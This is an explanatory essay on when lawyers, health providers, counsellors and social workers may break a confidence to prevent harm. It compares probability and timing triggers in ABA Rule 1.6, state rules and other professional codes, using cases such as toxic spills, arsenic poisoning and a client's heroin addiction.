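# Reasonably certain or imminent harm: when a confidence may be broken

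## What do a probability trigger and a timing trigger each ask?

Confidentiality is a professional's duty not to pass on what a client or patient has revealed. Lawyers, doctors, therapists and social workers all owe some form of it, usually with an exception for when keeping the secret would let someone die or suffer serious injury. Codes of conduct differ on whether this exception depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it will come, or both. Companies that run AI systems face the same choice when a user describes a plan to hurt someone.

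People speak more openly to a listener they trust to keep a secret. A patient who expects a therapist to repeat things may leave out whatever most needs treatment. The official comments to the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Confidentiality of Information* (1985), that state's version of the American lawyers' rule, give a further reason for lawyers to keep secrets. A lawyer who hears everything, including the damaging parts, can advise a client against wrongdoing, and almost all clients follow the advice. On this view, secrecy itself prevents some harm. The exception exists for the remaining cases, and the comments justify it by "the overriding value of life and physical integrity".

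People have long disputed whether the exception itself does damage. In *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers' Competing Obligations*, Dorf (2001) described the critics' argument that disclosure looks right in each individual case, but people who cannot rely on secrecy will hesitate to consult lawyers and will then break laws they would have obeyed with advice. Supporters of a wider exception replied that the rule only permits disclosure, so a worried client can look for a lawyer who puts loyalty first, and that modern business law is too complicated for anyone to manage without a lawyer. Dorf, a law professor, considered the few empirical studies largely inconclusive and doubted that data would change either side's mind.

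### The parts of a harm exception

A typical exception has four parts. Severity is how bad the harm must be. The trigger is the condition that must hold before the professional may break the confidence. A probability trigger concerns how likely the harm is, and a timing trigger concerns how soon it will come. The belief standard is how well grounded the professional's belief must be. Necessity means that disclosure (telling someone outside the relationship) must be needed to prevent the harm.

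One provision of the American health privacy rule, reproduced in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), contains all four. A health provider may disclose a patient's information if it "in good faith, believes" that doing so is "necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat" to someone's health or safety. "Serious" sets the severity, "imminent" is a timing trigger, and good faith is the belief standard. The provision limits the audience to people reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat, including its target.

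Under the Missouri comments, necessity means that a lawyer should first try, where practicable, to persuade the client to put things right, and should then reveal no more than the purpose requires. For example, if a document shows both an imminent danger to somebody and the client's unrelated fraud, the lawyer should black out the fraud, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *When does the duty to report override the duty of confidentiality*.

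Drafters can change one part of a disclosure rule without changing the others. American social workers may disclose to prevent "serious, foreseeable, and imminent harm", which combines a severity word ("serious"), a weak likelihood word ("foreseeable") and a timing word ("imminent"). *Ethical Standard of the Month*, from the National Association of Social Workers (NASW), explains that the code once required any third party in danger to be identifiable, and that a revision removed this requirement but left the trigger unchanged. Most codes leave the decision to the professional, but a North Dakota rule that lapsed in 2003 required disclosure when a client's act was likely to cause imminent death or injury (North Dakota Courts, 2001).

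### The lawyers' rule in 1983 and 2002

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The rules are not directly binding, but most states have adopted them in some form. Rule 1.6 covers confidentiality, and its paragraph (b)(1) contains the exception for death and injury. The ABA adopted the first version in 1983. Its governing body approved a replacement in August 2001, as part of a revision completed in 2002, and the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6* (2024) has the 2001 wording.

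| | 1983 text | 2002 text |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | A client's criminal act "likely to result in imminent death or substantial bodily harm" | "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm" |
| Likelihood | "likely" | "reasonably certain" |
| Timing | "imminent" | no timing word |
| Must the client be committing a crime? | Yes | No |

The 1983 text already required the harm to be likely as well as imminent, although people often describe the revision as a move from imminence to probability. The revision dropped the imminence requirement because it had excluded distant harms. It also dropped the requirement that the harm come from a client's crime, so the exception now covers accidents and the acts of other people. Finally, it replaced "likely" with "reasonably certain", which looks stricter because it is ordinarily a higher bar, but an official comment extends the phrase to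 a "present and substantial threat" of later harm.

A state can adopt these changes separately. California's rule, as the Contra Costa County Bar Association's *My Client has Threatened to Injure Somebody* summarises it, covers a criminal act likely to result in death or substantial bodily harm. The rule doesn't require the harm to be imminent, but it still requires a criminal act and still uses "likely", a lower standard than "reasonably certain".

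Both ABA texts have a small grammatical ambiguity. In "imminent death or substantial bodily harm", "imminent" may modify only "death", which would let a lawyer reveal a likely crime that would injure someone years from now. North Dakota fixed this by writing "imminent" twice. The 2002 text has the same ambiguity with "reasonably certain", and Missouri's version removes it by moving the phrase to the end, so that the rule covers death or substantial bodily harm "that is reasonably certain to occur".

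### Four cases

Likelihood is the chance that the harm will happen if nobody intervenes, and timing is how long it would take to happen. Both likely and unlikely harms can be near or distant, which gives four combinations.

| | Soon | Distant |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | A teenage patient makes a credible threat of an imminent attack on fellow students | A company refuses to clean up spilled plutonium that will reach the groundwater over a period of years |
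| **Unlikely** | A client known for empty outbursts shouts that he will kill a man standing down the corridor | A client starting a ten-year sentence mutters that he will find the witness when he gets out |

The example of the threat to the students comes from guidance by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which allows a mental health provider in that position to alert the police, a parent or the school. Every trigger described so far would permit disclosure here, so the case does little to help choose between them.

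Dorf invented the plutonium case to show what the 1983 rule left out. Employees of a client company accidentally spill the material, and the chief executive will not report it because a clean-up would hurt the quarterly results. The lawyer knows the plutonium will eventually poison people. The deaths are not imminent, so on Dorf's reading the 1983 rule required silence, while the new rule permits a warning.

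The law review note *The Attorney's Duty to Reveal a Client's Intended Future Criminal Conduct* begins with a client's remark that can serve as the outburst in the corridor: "I'm going to kill the guy who got me in this mess." The words are a plain threat, but if the lawyer has heard this client say such things a dozen times after bad hearings, and no violence has ever followed, a killing is unlikely. If it did happen, it would happen within minutes. The harm suggested by the prisoner's remark is neither likely nor imminent. Ten years is a long time for a grudge to last, and the lawyer has no other reason to think him dangerous.

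A pure probability trigger permits disclosure whenever harm is likely, whether it is near or distant (the top row of the grid). A pure timing trigger permits disclosure whenever the threatened harm is imminent, whether or not it is likely (the left-hand column, including the outburst). The 1983 text required both conditions, so it permitted disclosure only in the top left cell. The 2002 text permits it across the whole top row.

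Australian solicitors work under both kinds of trigger. Rule 9.2 of their conduct rules, set out in the Queensland Law Society's *Confidentiality*, lets a solicitor disclose to avoid "the probable commission of a serious criminal offence", whether or not the offence is imminent. The next exception in the rule allows disclosure to prevent "imminent serious physical harm", without requiring a crime or specifying how likely the harm must be. Either exception is enough on its own. Neither covers an injury that is likely but distant and not criminal, so if a client had spilled something poisonous that would probably injure people years later, the solicitor would have to ask whether keeping quiet about the spill was a serious offence.

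Few people who write a timing trigger want it to cover the corridor outburst, and in practice likelihood counts too. *Disclosure to prevent imminent serious physical harm*, guidance from the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner, which regulates lawyers in the state of Victoria, has a checklist for the "imminent" exception. It includes both whether there is a reasonable basis for thinking that the harm is about to happen and how likely the harm is. This fits ordinary usage, since an imminent storm is both close and expected. But a lawyer who takes "imminent" to refer only to timing will disclose more often than one who thinks the harm must also be likely, and the rule's wording does not settle which of them is right.

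Canadian usage adds uncertainty about what must be imminent. The Law Society of British Columbia's *Advice Decision-Making Assistant* describes an exception for "an imminent risk of death or serious bodily harm", which could mean that death is close or that the danger has begun but death is still far off. *Jones v. Smith* (1999) dealt with the exception to lawyer-client privilege, which protects communications between lawyer and client from use as evidence. The Supreme Court of Canada named seriousness, clarity and imminence as separate factors whose weight varies from case to case.

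Probability triggers also have a weakness, because a likelihood means little without a time period. The chance that Dorf's plutonium makes somebody ill is close to zero this month but close to one over thirty years. The 2002 text doesn't specify a period. A lawyer who assumes a short one will find the harm improbable and stay quiet, which in effect restores the timing trigger.

### Belief standard and trigger

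Under the 2002 rule, a lawyer may reveal information to the extent the lawyer "reasonably believes necessary" to prevent "reasonably certain" death or injury. The first "reasonably" applies to the lawyer's belief, and the second applies to the certainty of the harm.

The American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship* defines "reasonably believes" fairly exactly. A lawyer believes something if they actually suppose it to be true, and reasonably believes it if the circumstances also make that belief reasonable. Conduct is "reasonable" if it is that of a reasonably prudent and competent lawyer. None of these definitions addresses how probable an injury must be.

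A lawyer can have excellent grounds for believing that a harm is unlikely. Suppose a careful engineer's report gives a client's garden wall a one in twenty chance of ever falling on a passer-by. The lawyer who reads it has a well-founded belief that the harm will probably not happen, which meets the belief standard but not the probability trigger. Now suppose a lawyer dislikes a client's manner and becomes convinced, for no other reason, that the client will kill his wife. The rule does not permit disclosure on such a hunch, even if the client does intend to kill her.

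If a client lies convincingly, the lawyer may have every reason to think that a death is coming when none is. It is hard to read the 2002 text as requiring that the harm be reasonably certain in fact. Read literally, the text applies "reasonably believes" only to the necessity of disclosure, but nobody can reasonably believe that a warning is necessary to prevent a death without also reasonably believing that the death is coming. The 1983 text was clearer on this point. Its words "that the lawyer believes is likely" made likelihood a matter of the lawyer's belief, and it did not require that belief to be reasonable.

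Health professionals in the United States face a more lenient standard of belief. The privacy rule presumes good faith when a provider relies on actual knowledge or on a credible report from someone with apparent knowledge or authority. According to HHS's *What constitutes a "serious and imminent" threat*, the department would not second-guess a professional's good-faith belief that a patient poses such a threat. The professional must still believe the threat is both serious and imminent, so a code can be lenient about how well founded a belief must be while remaining strict about its content.

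### False alarms and missed harms

Any trigger will sometimes give the wrong result. A false alarm is a disclosure made when no harm was coming. A missed harm is one that disclosure would have prevented, but the trigger neither permitted nor prompted the professional to disclose it.

A lawyer can raise a false alarm or miss a real harm without misconduct. A lawyer deceived by a client can raise a false alarm while obeying the rule, and a lawyer who kept quiet about the plutonium in 1990 would also have been obeying it. Where disclosure is optional, a lawyer may also miss a harm by choosing not to speak, which does not break the rule under the Missouri comments.

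The two kinds of trigger produce different mixes of these errors. Suppose there are a thousand outbursts like the one in the corridor, each with a one per cent chance of leading to a killing that day. A pure timing trigger permits disclosure in all of them. If the lawyers speak every time, and every warning works, they save about ten people and raise about 990 false alarms. A probability trigger set at ninety per cent permits none of these disclosures, so there are no false alarms and about ten people die. If the lawyers' estimates are accurate, a ninety per cent trigger also limits false alarms to about one in ten disclosures over many cases. A timing trigger sets no such limit, because a harm can be imminent and still very improbable.

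False alarms harm the person whose confidence is broken. Police may question or detain a client who was only angry, and in California a lawyer who has disclosed may have to testify against the client at trial. Missed harms fall on someone else, often a person who did not know of the danger. Doubt about whether the trigger has been met can also lead to missed harms. In a fact sheet on a proposed change to the privacy rule, HHS (2020) described a concern that providers were withholding disclosures they thought necessary because they could not tell how imminent a threat was and feared penalties for guessing wrong.

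Missed harms are also easier to count than unnecessary disclosures. A missed harm leaves a victim, and an inquiry may later find out who knew. But when no violence follows a disclosure, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the warning prevented an attack or no attack was coming.

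## What counts as reasonably certain harm under the lawyers' rule?

The 2002 rule permits disclosure to prevent "reasonably certain" death or substantial bodily harm. The rule does not define the phrase, but Comment [6], one of its official notes, does. Missouri, Illinois, North Dakota and Vermont have versions of this comment. Under the version that the Supreme Court of Missouri adopted, harm meets this standard in two situations. Either it "will be suffered imminently", or somebody faces a "present and substantial threat" of suffering it later unless the lawyer acts. Lawyers call alternatives like these limbs, so the definition has an imminence limb and a threat limb.

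### The imminence limb and the threat limb

Either limb is enough to make harm reasonably certain, so the harm need not be imminent. A lawyer who learns of a slow danger, such as Dorf's plutonium, can rely on the threat limb.

The imminence part of the test covers only harm that "will" happen soon, so timing alone is not enough. An empty outburst in the corridor does not meet it, because the lawyer has no good reason to expect a killing.

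In the comment's wording about threats, "present" describes the threat, so the poison must already be in the ground, although the illness may be years away. "Substantial" refers to how likely the harm is, but the comment gives no number. In ordinary speech, a one in four chance of dying is a substantial threat, but nobody would call the death reasonably certain. The comment therefore requires less certainty than the rule's own words suggest, though how much less is open to argument. A comment explains a rule and cannot replace it, so a cautious lawyer may still wait until the harm is close to certain, while a colleague who relies on the comment may speak when it is much less likely.

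Read literally, the two limbs leave a gap. Suppose there is a one in four chance that a client will kill somebody tonight. The imminence limb does not apply because the killing probably won't happen, and the threat limb does not apply because it concerns harm "at a later date". If the same chance were spread over the next year, the threat limb would apply. It seems unlikely that anyone meant to give lawyers more freedom to prevent a distant death than a near one. The simplest repair is to read "later" as any time after the lawyer learns of the threat.

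### Toxic waste in a town's water supply

In an example from Comment [6], a client accidentally releases toxic waste into the water supply of a town, and the lawyer knows about it. The lawyer may warn the authorities if drinking the water carries a "present and substantial risk" of a deadly or disabling disease and disclosure is necessary to eliminate the threat or reduce the number of victims.

The 1983 text would have required silence in this case, because an accident is not a criminal act and the disease may take years to appear. The lawyer in the example is sure about the discharge, and uncertainty about its effects does not rule out disclosure because the comment requires only a substantial risk of disease. The lawyer may disclose even if some residents have already drunk enough of the water to fall ill, since a warning can still protect the rest.

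The example does not settle whether the lawyer should assess the risk to each resident or to the town as a whole. Suppose 20,000 people drink the water and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of serious illness. Any one resident is very unlikely to fall ill, but about twenty people probably will, and the chance that nobody does is roughly two in a billion. The comment's phrase "a person who drinks the water" fits either calculation. Its mention of "the number of victims" favours counting across the town, which would make the harm almost certain.

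Flatt (2020), an environmental law professor, supports the wider view in *Disclosing the Danger*, arguing that the death or injury does not have to be immediate or traceable to a specific individual. Flatt extends the argument to greenhouse gas emissions, which together cause deaths from heat, fire and disease. No state supreme court had applied the rule that way when the article appeared.

According to Flatt, few if any lawyers have faced ethics complaints over hazardous waste, probably because the government has a legal duty to clean up a release once it learns of one. If officials already know about the waste and are dealing with it, a lawyer's disclosure doesn't prevent further harm, however dangerous the waste is.

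### The Restatement's factors and illustrations

The Restatement (Third) of the Law Governing Lawyers (2000), a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, covers the same exception in section 66. An advisory opinion, the Illinois State Bar Association's *Disclosure of client confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death* (2017), lists five of its factors for deciding whether disclosure is necessary to prevent reasonably certain harm:

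- how likely it appears that death or serious injury will actually result without disclosure
- whether the consequences would be irreversible
- whether the victims know about the danger, and whether they are counting on the lawyer for protection
- how the lawyer and the client have dealt with each other in the past
- how badly disclosure might affect the client

None of the five factors is about how soon the harm will come, and only likelihood bears directly on whether the harm is reasonably certain. The other four help a lawyer decide whether to disclose a harm that is certain enough. They suit the ABA rule, which leaves the lawyer a choice, but fit less well in Illinois, where a lawyer must disclose once the rule's conditions are met and so can't stay silent to avoid damage to the client.

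The opinion also describes three of the Restatement's illustrations. In one, a client reveals that he has set a mechanical device to burn down a building where people live. The lawyer may disclose this, even though the client may face criminal charges as a result. The lawyer does not have to predict whether the client will carry out a plan, because the client has nothing more to do before the fire starts. The timing does not change the answer, because the threat limb covers a fire due next month just as the imminence limb covers one due tonight.

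Another illustration concerns a lawyer defending a personal injury claim. A consulting physician tells the lawyer that the plaintiff has a life-threatening condition, which the plaintiff doesn't know about and surgery could repair. The lawyer may tell the plaintiff, although nobody has made a threat, the client has committed no crime, and nobody can say when the condition would kill.

The Restatement does not allow a lawyer to disclose that a client has unknowingly used a risky component in its products if the chance of serious injury to a user is slight and depends on a highly unlikely combination of circumstances. Even if the lawyer is completely sure that the products contain the component, the injury is too improbable to permit disclosure.

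The Illinois State Bar Association's summary of this illustration gives no sales figures, though whether harm is reasonably certain may depend on them. Suppose each user has a one in a million chance of injury. If the client has sold 10,000 units, the chance that anyone gets hurt is about one in a hundred. If it has sold twenty million, about twenty people will probably get hurt, as many as in the poisoned town. A lawyer who counts victims across all users would treat those twenty injuries as reasonably certain, while a lawyer who looks at the risk to one user would stay quiet. The illustration is easy to reconcile with the water-supply example if the component has few users, or if the water is seriously dangerous to each person who drinks it. For a mass-market product with a tiny risk, it is unclear which calculation a lawyer should use.

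### A client addicted to heroin

The Illinois State Bar Association wrote Opinion 17-01 in answer to a lawyer whose client was addicted to heroin and opioids and also took cocaine, marijuana and methadone. The client faced a drug possession charge, could not stop using heroin, and was breaking the conditions of release on bond. At court hearings the client appeared severely impaired but stayed silent and let the lawyer speak. The lawyer asked whether the confidentiality rule required him to tell the judge about the addictions to prevent the client's death or serious injury.

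Illinois uses the same trigger for disclosure as the ABA, but its lawyers "shall" disclose where the ABA text uses "may". The association read Comment [6] to mean that the harm does not always have to be immediate, but there must "at the least" be a present and substantial threat of it. This is slightly stricter than the comment, which gives two conditions that make harm reasonably certain without ruling out others.

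The association applied the Restatement's factors and illustrations to the client. It accepted that the addictions were serious and might kill the client at some unknown time. But everyone with such an addiction runs that risk, and the association found the danger "sufficiently remote in time and uncertain of occurrence" to fall outside the rule. The lawyer's knowledge of the addictions alone did not oblige him to tell the court.

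The association would not act on a base rate alone, meaning how common the feared event is in the whole group, in this case people addicted to heroin. The lawyer would need information showing that this client was in more danger than the addiction itself implied. The association gave two examples, either of which might have changed the result: a history of attempted suicide or self-injury, and believable threats of self-harm.

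Remoteness in time is the less convincing of the association's two reasons. Any dose of heroin can be fatal, so the timing of the death was unknown rather than remote, and it might have come that night or never. The Restatement allows disclosure in the case of the plaintiff with the undiagnosed condition, who could also die at an unknown time.

Other differences between the two cases explain the results better. The plaintiff is unaware of the danger, and a warning can lead to an operation that removes it. The addicted client presumably knew that heroin is dangerous, and a judge who heard about continued drug use might have sent the client to jail. The client's awareness and the likely damage to the client both weigh against disclosure under the Restatement's factors, although the opinion does not apply them one by one.

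The association was "somewhat comforted" that the lawyer might be able to help in another way, under Illinois Rule 1.14, which covers clients whose ability to make decisions is impaired. If such a client is at risk of substantial harm and cannot look after their own interests, the lawyer may take protective action, such as consulting people who can help or asking for a guardian. The lawyer may reveal as much as this action requires, even when death is not reasonably certain. Courts and disciplinary agencies often consider the association's opinions but do not have to follow them.

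### Other states' wording

States have changed both the conditions for disclosure and whether it is required or only permitted. Flatt counted twelve states that require disclosure to prevent death or serious injury, thirty-seven that permit it, and one, Massachusetts, that mixes the two approaches. Five of the twelve, including Illinois and North Dakota, require disclosure when harm is reasonably certain. The other seven, including Texas, require it when a crime or fraud is likely to cause the harm.

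North Dakota's current rule has the same trigger, including both parts of Comment [6] and the water-supply example, but under it the lawyer who knows about the toxic waste "must" tell the authorities.

California's trigger, a crime "likely" to cause death or serious injury, has stayed the same through more than one redrafting. *Drafting Team Report and Recommendation* (Zipser, Brown and colleagues, 2015) reproduced an older rule with the same trigger. The present Rule 1.6 replaced that rule in November 2018, according to the State Bar of California's *California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2023). The State Bar's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) would add comments about artificial intelligence but leave the trigger unchanged.

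California's comments do not define "likely". They allow a lawyer to consider whether the harm is imminent, but imminence is "not a prerequisite" for disclosure. The lawyer should also consider whether the person has made similar threats before and ever acted on them. This factor would weigh heavily against reporting the outburst in the corridor. Disclosure is ordinarily a last resort. If the client calls off the crime and the danger passes, the lawyer can no longer disclose.

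Vermont also uses "likely", and its lawyers must disclose when a criminal act is likely to kill or seriously injure someone other than the person committing it. The comment to Vermont's rule defines "likely" by the same imminence and threat tests as "reasonably certain", so the two expressions mean much the same there, although "likely" sounds like a lower bar. If the danger is only to the person acting, disclosure is optional, out of respect for personal autonomy and privacy, according to the comment.

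Texas has a more complicated test. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* (1989) requires a lawyer to disclose when a client is likely to commit a crime or fraud and that act is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The lawyer must have information "clearly establishing" both points. This wording is still in force. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Approval of Amendments to Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* (2025) changed only the rule's references to the rules of evidence.

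Both of the "likely" requirements in the Texas rule can be met even when a death is less likely than not. If "likely" means more than half, a 60 per cent chance that the client will act and a 60 per cent chance that the act will kill someone satisfy both, though the chance of a death is only 36 per cent. The words "clearly establishing" make the test stricter by requiring strong information. The comments justify this by the difficulty of knowing whether a client will carry out a criminal purpose.

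A Texas lawyer whose information falls short of this standard may still disclose it. A separate exception permits disclosure whenever the lawyer has reason to believe it is necessary to prevent the client from committing any crime or fraud, and another covers a client's suicide. The comments list the "magnitude, proximity, and likelihood" of the wrong among the factors to consider, so timing is a factor but not a requirement. North Dakota's exception for death and injury gives lawyers no such choice. A lawyer there must disclose if the harm is reasonably certain, and the exception does not permit disclosure if it is not.

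The table applies these wordings to four cases. Missouri's answers in the water, plaintiff and fire cases follow the comment and the Restatement. The other entries follow from the text of each rule rather than from decided cases. "No" means the state's exceptions for harm or crime do not allow disclosure.

| Case | Missouri | Illinois | North Dakota | California | Vermont | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
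| Accidental toxic discharge, no crime | May | Must | Must | No | No | No |
| Plaintiff's unknown fatal condition | May | Must | Must | No | No | No |
| Client's device to burn an occupied building | May | Must | Must | May | Must | Must |
| Client's heroin addiction, nothing more | No | May | No | Probably no | May | May |

Whether a rule requires a crime affects these results more than whether it says "likely" or "reasonably certain". A California lawyer who learns about the plaintiff's condition cannot use the exception, however certain the death is. But the comments expressly allow the lawyer to explain to the client why consenting to disclosure may be in the client's interest. The accidental discharge may come within the narrower rules if the client then commits a crime by concealing it or letting it continue. Vermont's version of the water-supply example omits the word "accidentally",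 which fits a rule about criminal acts.

The heroin case has a different result in Illinois, Texas and Vermont, which let a lawyer reveal information when necessary to prevent a client's crime, even if nobody is likely to die. Possessing heroin is a crime, so a lawyer there could tell the judge about the drug use if that would stop it, without deciding whether an overdose was reasonably certain. The Illinois permission is in Rule 1.6(b)(1). The lawyer with the addicted client had asked only about the duty to disclose, and the association's opinion does not discuss the permission.

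Another rule can require disclosure even where the confidentiality rule only permits it. Flatt points to Model Rule 4.1(b), which forbids a lawyer to withhold an important fact when disclosure is necessary to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless the confidentiality rule prohibits that disclosure. Once harm is reasonably certain, the confidentiality rule no longer prohibits disclosure. Suppose a company is fraudulently selling a product that will poison its buyers, and the lawyer can avoid assisting the fraud only by revealing the danger. The lawyer must reveal it, even in a state whose confidentiality rule uses "may".

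## What goes wrong when harm must be imminent?

A professional who has to wait until a harm is imminent may find that a warning can no longer prevent it. Disclosure may still prevent a stabbing seconds before the blow, but if a chemical takes twenty years to kill, disclosure has to come about twenty years before the death. The ABA dropped "imminent" from its rule partly because of slow poisons like this. Counsellors also dropped the word, while social workers kept it.

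### How "imminent" entered the lawyers' rule

Early American codes did not require lawyers to consider how soon a client's crime would happen. Harrington (2003), in *Reevaluating the Duty of Confidentiality*, traces an exception for future crimes back to the ABA's canons of 1928. The code that replaced the canons in 1969 let a lawyer reveal a client's intention to commit any crime, no matter when the client planned to commit it.

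In 1977 the ABA set up a commission under Robert Kutak to write new rules, partly because Watergate, which implicated many lawyers, had damaged the profession's reputation. The commission wanted to let lawyers prevent serious financial loss, as well as physical harm, by disclosing a client's plans. In 1983 the House of Delegates, the ABA's governing body, rejected the financial exception and added "imminent" to the exception for death and injury.

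Geoffrey Hazard, the law professor who was the commission's reporter, or chief drafter, thought the word "imminent" was unnecessary. His view has some support, because the rest of the sentence already allowed disclosure only if the crime was likely to kill or seriously injure someone and the lawyer believed that disclosure was necessary to prevent it. Disclosure was not yet necessary while the lawyer still had a good chance of talking the client out of the crime, so the rule would have required silence then even without "imminent".

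Many states did not adopt the word "imminent". In *Cries and Whispers* (1997), which is about lawyers and environmental hazards, law professor Irma Russell counted 22 jurisdictions that had left it out. Some had kept a wider exception. A later ABA commission found 25 jurisdictions that let a lawyer reveal a client's intention to commit any crime.

### Why the ABA removed it

The Ethics 2000 Commission, which began reviewing the Model Rules in 1997, proposed replacing "imminent" with "reasonably certain" so that the rule would cover present threats of later injury, such as those from some toxic substances. It considered the existing rule "out of step with public policy" and with most states' rules. It also cited the overriding importance of human life and wanted the rule to agree with the Restatement.

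Only the point about toxic substances is an argument specifically against requiring imminence. The others would support widening the exception in almost any way. The commission also dropped the crime requirement and tried again to add an exception for financial harm.

Nancy Moore, a law professor who helped draft the proposals, defended them in PBS NewsHour's *Keeping Confidences*. She argued that society had changed since the earlier rules, and gave the example of a client who negligently spills toxic chemicals into a city's water supply. David Pasternak, a former president of the Los Angeles County Bar Association, replied that people had worried about toxic water twenty years before too. Pasternak was right about the history, but his point doesn't support the old rule, because if the danger was already familiar in 1983, the House had less excuse for adopting a rule that didn't cover it.

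According to Harrington, the delegates approved the new exception for physical harm, which dropped the word "imminent", without much opposition, but rejected the financial exception by 255 votes to 151.

Harrington calls "reasonably certain" a lesser standard than "imminent". This is true of timing but less clearly true of likelihood, because "reasonably certain" also replaced "likely".

Some bad results under the 1983 rule came from its requirement of a crime rather than from imminence. Harrington describes a client who has already put poison in a city's water supply. The deaths could be hours away, but on Harrington's reading the lawyer had to stay silent, because the rule allowed disclosure only to prevent a crime and the client had already committed this one. A lawyer might have answered that a murder is not complete until somebody dies. Deleting the requirement of a crime settled that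 argument, which deleting "imminent" alone would not have done.

### Arsenic, toxic exposure and plutonium

Russell's criticism of the word "imminent" includes a case in which the harm builds up gradually. A client is poisoning someone with small doses of arsenic. No single dose is enough to kill on its own, so after the first dose, or the tenth, death is still not imminent. Read literally, the 1983 rule makes the lawyer wait to disclose the poisoning until the client is about to give the fatal dose.

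The lawyer would have trouble recognising that dose. Which one kills depends on the victim's health and on how much damage the earlier doses have done, and the poisoner may not know either. Meanwhile, the victim grows sicker and may never fully recover. The lawyer learns very little by waiting, because a client who has given ten doses has already shown that the danger is real.

A lawyer who wanted to disclose earlier could have tried to avoid the literal reading. The 1983 text also covered "substantial bodily harm", so the lawyer could disclose once the next few doses were likely to make the victim seriously ill. Where the wording let "imminent" modify only "death", the lawyer could disclose even earlier, once the victim was likely to become seriously ill at any future date.

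Russell also considered a hazardous substance that will kill some percentage of those exposed, when nobody can tell which of them will die. In the arsenic case the right moment to speak is hard to recognise, but with a substance that kills slowly enough it may never come.

Suppose a client's factory illegally releases a chemical over a neighbourhood of 10,000 people. Each year of exposure gives each resident a one in a thousand chance of a cancer that kills twenty years later, so each year of releases leads to about ten deaths. The lawyer finds out in the first year, when no death is imminent. Twenty years later the first victims are about to die, but no warning can undo their exposure. A warning then would still protect people from that year's releases, but the deaths it prevented would also have been twenty years away.

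By the time a death from the exposure is imminent, it can no longer be prevented, so a lawyer who reads the rule literally never gets permission to speak. After twenty years of silence, about 200 people have received an exposure that will kill them.

The same problem arises whenever the last chance to prevent a harm passes before the harm counts as imminent. If "imminent" means within a week, and the last chance to prevent the harm comes a month before it happens, then no one can prevent the harm once it is imminent. A lawyer could avoid this by stretching "imminent" to mean within a month, but covering the factory would mean stretching it to twenty years, and the word would then exclude almost nothing.

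Environmental law uses "imminent" more loosely. A federal waste statute allows lawsuits over an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the US Supreme Court read this to require a threat that exists now, although its effects may come later. A lawyer could not easily borrow this meaning, because "imminent" describes the death in the 1983 lawyers' rule, not the endangerment.

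In the plutonium case from Dorf's commentary on the 2001 vote, unlike the factory case, a warning would remain useful for years. The plutonium starts in an open field behind a power plant, where a clean-up crew could remove it. Once it reaches the groundwater, officials could still tell people not to drink the water, but the clean-up would be much harder. A lawyer who must wait until the harm is imminent cannot give a warning while the plutonium is still easier to remove.

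Nobody else is likely to step in while the lawyer waits, because in Dorf's account the contamination may not be discovered for years. The lawyer has already told the chief executive to notify the Environmental Protection Agency and start cleaning up, but the executive refused, asking who was going to know.

Dorf contrasts this with a client, Ralphie, who mentions on his way out of the lawyer's office that he plans to "whack that punk Jackie". Dorf treats this as an easy case in which the 1983 rule lets the lawyer warn Jackie. But Ralphie has not said when he will do it, and he might mean that evening or whenever Jackie next comes to town. A lawyer who took "imminent" seriously would have to ask when, and a client who guessed the reason for the question might stop talking.

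A rule that requires imminent harm can fail to cover a likely killing when its date is unknown. The lawyer may be quite sure that Ralphie means it and still be unable to say that the killing is imminent. Even a listener with clinical training may have little basis for estimating the date.

Waiting until harm is imminent also leaves less time for a warning to work. Suppose a client plans a shooting for Friday and the lawyer decides on Thursday night that it has become imminent. The police may need to find the client, check whether he has a gun and perhaps get a warrant. A call on Monday would have given them four days, and the lawyer might have known just as much then.

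### Counsellors, social workers, health providers and communications companies

Other rule-makers have handled the word "imminent" differently. The table compares the lawyers' rule with the codes of the American Counseling Association and the National Association of Social Workers, the federal health privacy rule, and the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts what communications companies may reveal about customers and their messages.

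| Rule | Earlier wording | Later wording | Timing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers (ABA model) | "imminent death or substantial bodily harm" | "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm" | Removed |
| Counsellors | "clear and imminent danger" | "serious and foreseeable harm" | Removed |
| Social workers | "serious, foreseeable, and imminent harm" | No change | Kept |
| Health privacy rule | "serious and imminent threat" | No change, despite a 2021 proposal | Kept |
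| Stored Communications Act | "immediate danger" | "danger", in an emergency that requires disclosure "without delay" | Removed from the danger, kept for the disclosure |

The counsellors' association used "clear and imminent danger" in its 1995 code, replaced the phrase in 2005 and kept the new wording in its 2014 edition. The 2005 revision also added a section on terminally ill clients, which let counsellors choose whether to break a confidence when such a client was thinking of hastening death. The phrase may have been replaced partly because "imminent danger" is an awkward test for someone who will die soon anyway.

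The new wording also suits infectious disease. A client who will not tell a sexual partner about a life-threatening infection may give the partner an illness that takes years to develop. The 2014 code allows a counsellor to warn an identifiable person at serious and foreseeable risk of catching the disease, no matter when the illness would begin.

"Foreseeable" is a weak replacement if the aim is to limit disclosure to likely harms. A counsellor can foresee that a depressed client might attempt suicide while thinking it improbable. The 1995 phrase at least required the danger to be "clear". The change therefore lets counsellors disclose to prevent slow harms, but also some unlikely ones, which will produce more false alarms. The ABA partly avoided this problem by choosing "reasonably certain", although Comment [6] then weakened that requirement.

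Social workers face a stricter test, because the harm must be serious, foreseeable and imminent. In the case of the infected client, the result depends on whether the social worker counts the infection or the later illness as the harm. The partner might catch the infection that night but not fall ill for years, so only the infection would be imminent. The code doesn't settle the choice. Treating the infection as the harm makes more sense, because a warning is useful only before the partner catches it.

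The two codes also differ on who must be in danger. The counsellors' general exception protects "clients or identified others", while the social workers' code no longer requires the person at risk to be identifiable. A social worker can therefore warn about an attack planned for that afternoon on a crowd of strangers, and a counsellor can warn a named person about a danger several years away. The counsellors' exception excludes the victims of Russell's hazardous substance because they are unidentified, and the social workers' exception excludes them because their deaths are distant.

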